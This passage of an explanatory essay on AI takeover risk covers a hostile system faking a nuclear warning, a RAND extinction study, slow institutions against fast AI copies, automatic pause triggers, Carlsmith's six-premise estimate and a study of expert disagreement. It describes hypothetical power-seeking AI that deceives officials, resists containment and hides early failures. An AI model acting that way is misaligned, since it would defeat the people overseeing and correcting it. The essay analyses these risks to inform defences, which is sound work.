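A hostile system might also try to use nuclear weapons. It might not have to break into the launch systems if it could convince the people in charge that an attack was under way. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A faster, automated response would have removed the safeguard his doubts provided.

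In a 2025 RAND study, Vermeer and two colleagues tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat of human extinction. They found that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet, but they couldn't rule out extinction from engineered pathogens or deliberate overheating of the climate.

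The study is encouraging for resistance, because the routes to extinction it describes need large physical operations that people might notice. But a group of survivors large enough to save the species might be far too small to take back control, so the study is much less informative about takeover than about extinction.

### Decisions that take weeks

Governments are slow compared with any AI system. At 20 times human speed, each copy of the system can do 40 weeks of thinking while a committee spends two weeks on a decision. The system can't use all that time well if it is waiting for equipment, but it can prepare a response to every decision the committee is likely to make.

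Even careful experts can take months to assess the risks from an AI company's models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This judgement came 16 weeks after the date it concerned, even though METR had unusually good access.

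Institutions can act quickly if they decide in advance what to do. American stock exchanges automatically halt trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls by 7 percent early enough in the day. A similar rule could pause an AI system if it copied its weights or contacted an unauthorised computer. It is hard to choose a signal that a clever system can't avoid triggering and that doesn't cause frequent false alarms. Chan and colleagues want governments to write emergency plans now, because legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up.

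Slow institutions can also obstruct a hostile system. It may have to win over a ministry, a parliament, the courts and several companies to gain lasting authority, and people in each can refuse or ask awkward questions. Chan and colleagues warn that such checks work only while no one can think and act far more effectively than everyone else. The checks would probably delay a system with a modest lead for longer than one with a very large lead.

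### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) tried to estimate how likely the whole argument is to be true. He considered AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that make plans and understand how power would help them. He gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the previous ones were true.

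| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
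| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate was about 5 percent, which he called subjective and highly unstable. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. To reach 10 percent by changing only the fifth premise, he would have had to raise that premise's probability from 40 to about 78 percent.

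The overall figure includes the chance that nobody builds such systems or that they turn out well. The fifth premise is the relevant one for a system that is already hostile and powerful. Carlsmith gave it less than an even chance because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times that of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of the loss of all human power. People tend to notice serious failures and correct them, and they could do so here by withdrawing faulty systems, changing how they train new ones and using better-behaved AI against the rest. Misaligned systems would also compete with one another, since their goals may differ. All of this works better if progress is slow enough for people to learn from one failure before the next.

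Carlsmith thought these corrections might fail. A power-seeking system would actively resist efforts to contain it, unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Such a system might also avoid the small failures that would give people a warning. By the time misaligned systems had done a trillion dollars of damage, society would evidently have been using dangerous AI on a large scale.

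Carlsmith's 40 percent covers a broader range of scenarios than Amodei's country of geniuses. He doesn't assume a sudden jump or a single dominant system, and his fifth premise would also be true if many separate systems together pushed people out of power. A coordinated population of 50 million fast copies would be harder to correct than most of the failures he had in mind, but his reasons for doubt would still apply if other developers had similar systems.

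### Where experts part ways

People who disagree about these risks mostly want the same outcome. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI. They compared the arguments for 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with those for 106 pessimistic ones, and looked for the premises where each pair first diverged. About 40 percent of these basic disagreements were about cause and effect, and 26 percent were about forecasts. Another 19 percent were about current facts, half the share expected from how often speakers mentioned them, and 11 percent were about values.

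Two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, disagree about this, with LeCun the more optimistic. LeCun expects advanced AI to emerge gradually and breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage. He thinks each person's AI assistant will block manipulative AI systems much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and eventually to modify themselves, and argues that avoiding even one fatal failure would require the equivalent of software that stays free of bugs for a century. Koçak and colleagues trace the dispute to three questions: whether progress will be slow enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a world with many good AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure, and whether people's long record of developing countermeasures is relevant to a failure that leaves no second chance.

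Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and most of them never answered each other directly. But the study's main finding, that experts differ more over forecasts and causes than over morals, matches that of an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months. People can check a forecast about the pace of progress within a year or two, and METR's estimate is already some evidence against slow progress. It is much harder to know in advance whether the world could recover from a serious failure, because the systems that have failed so far were too weak to stop people from correcting them.
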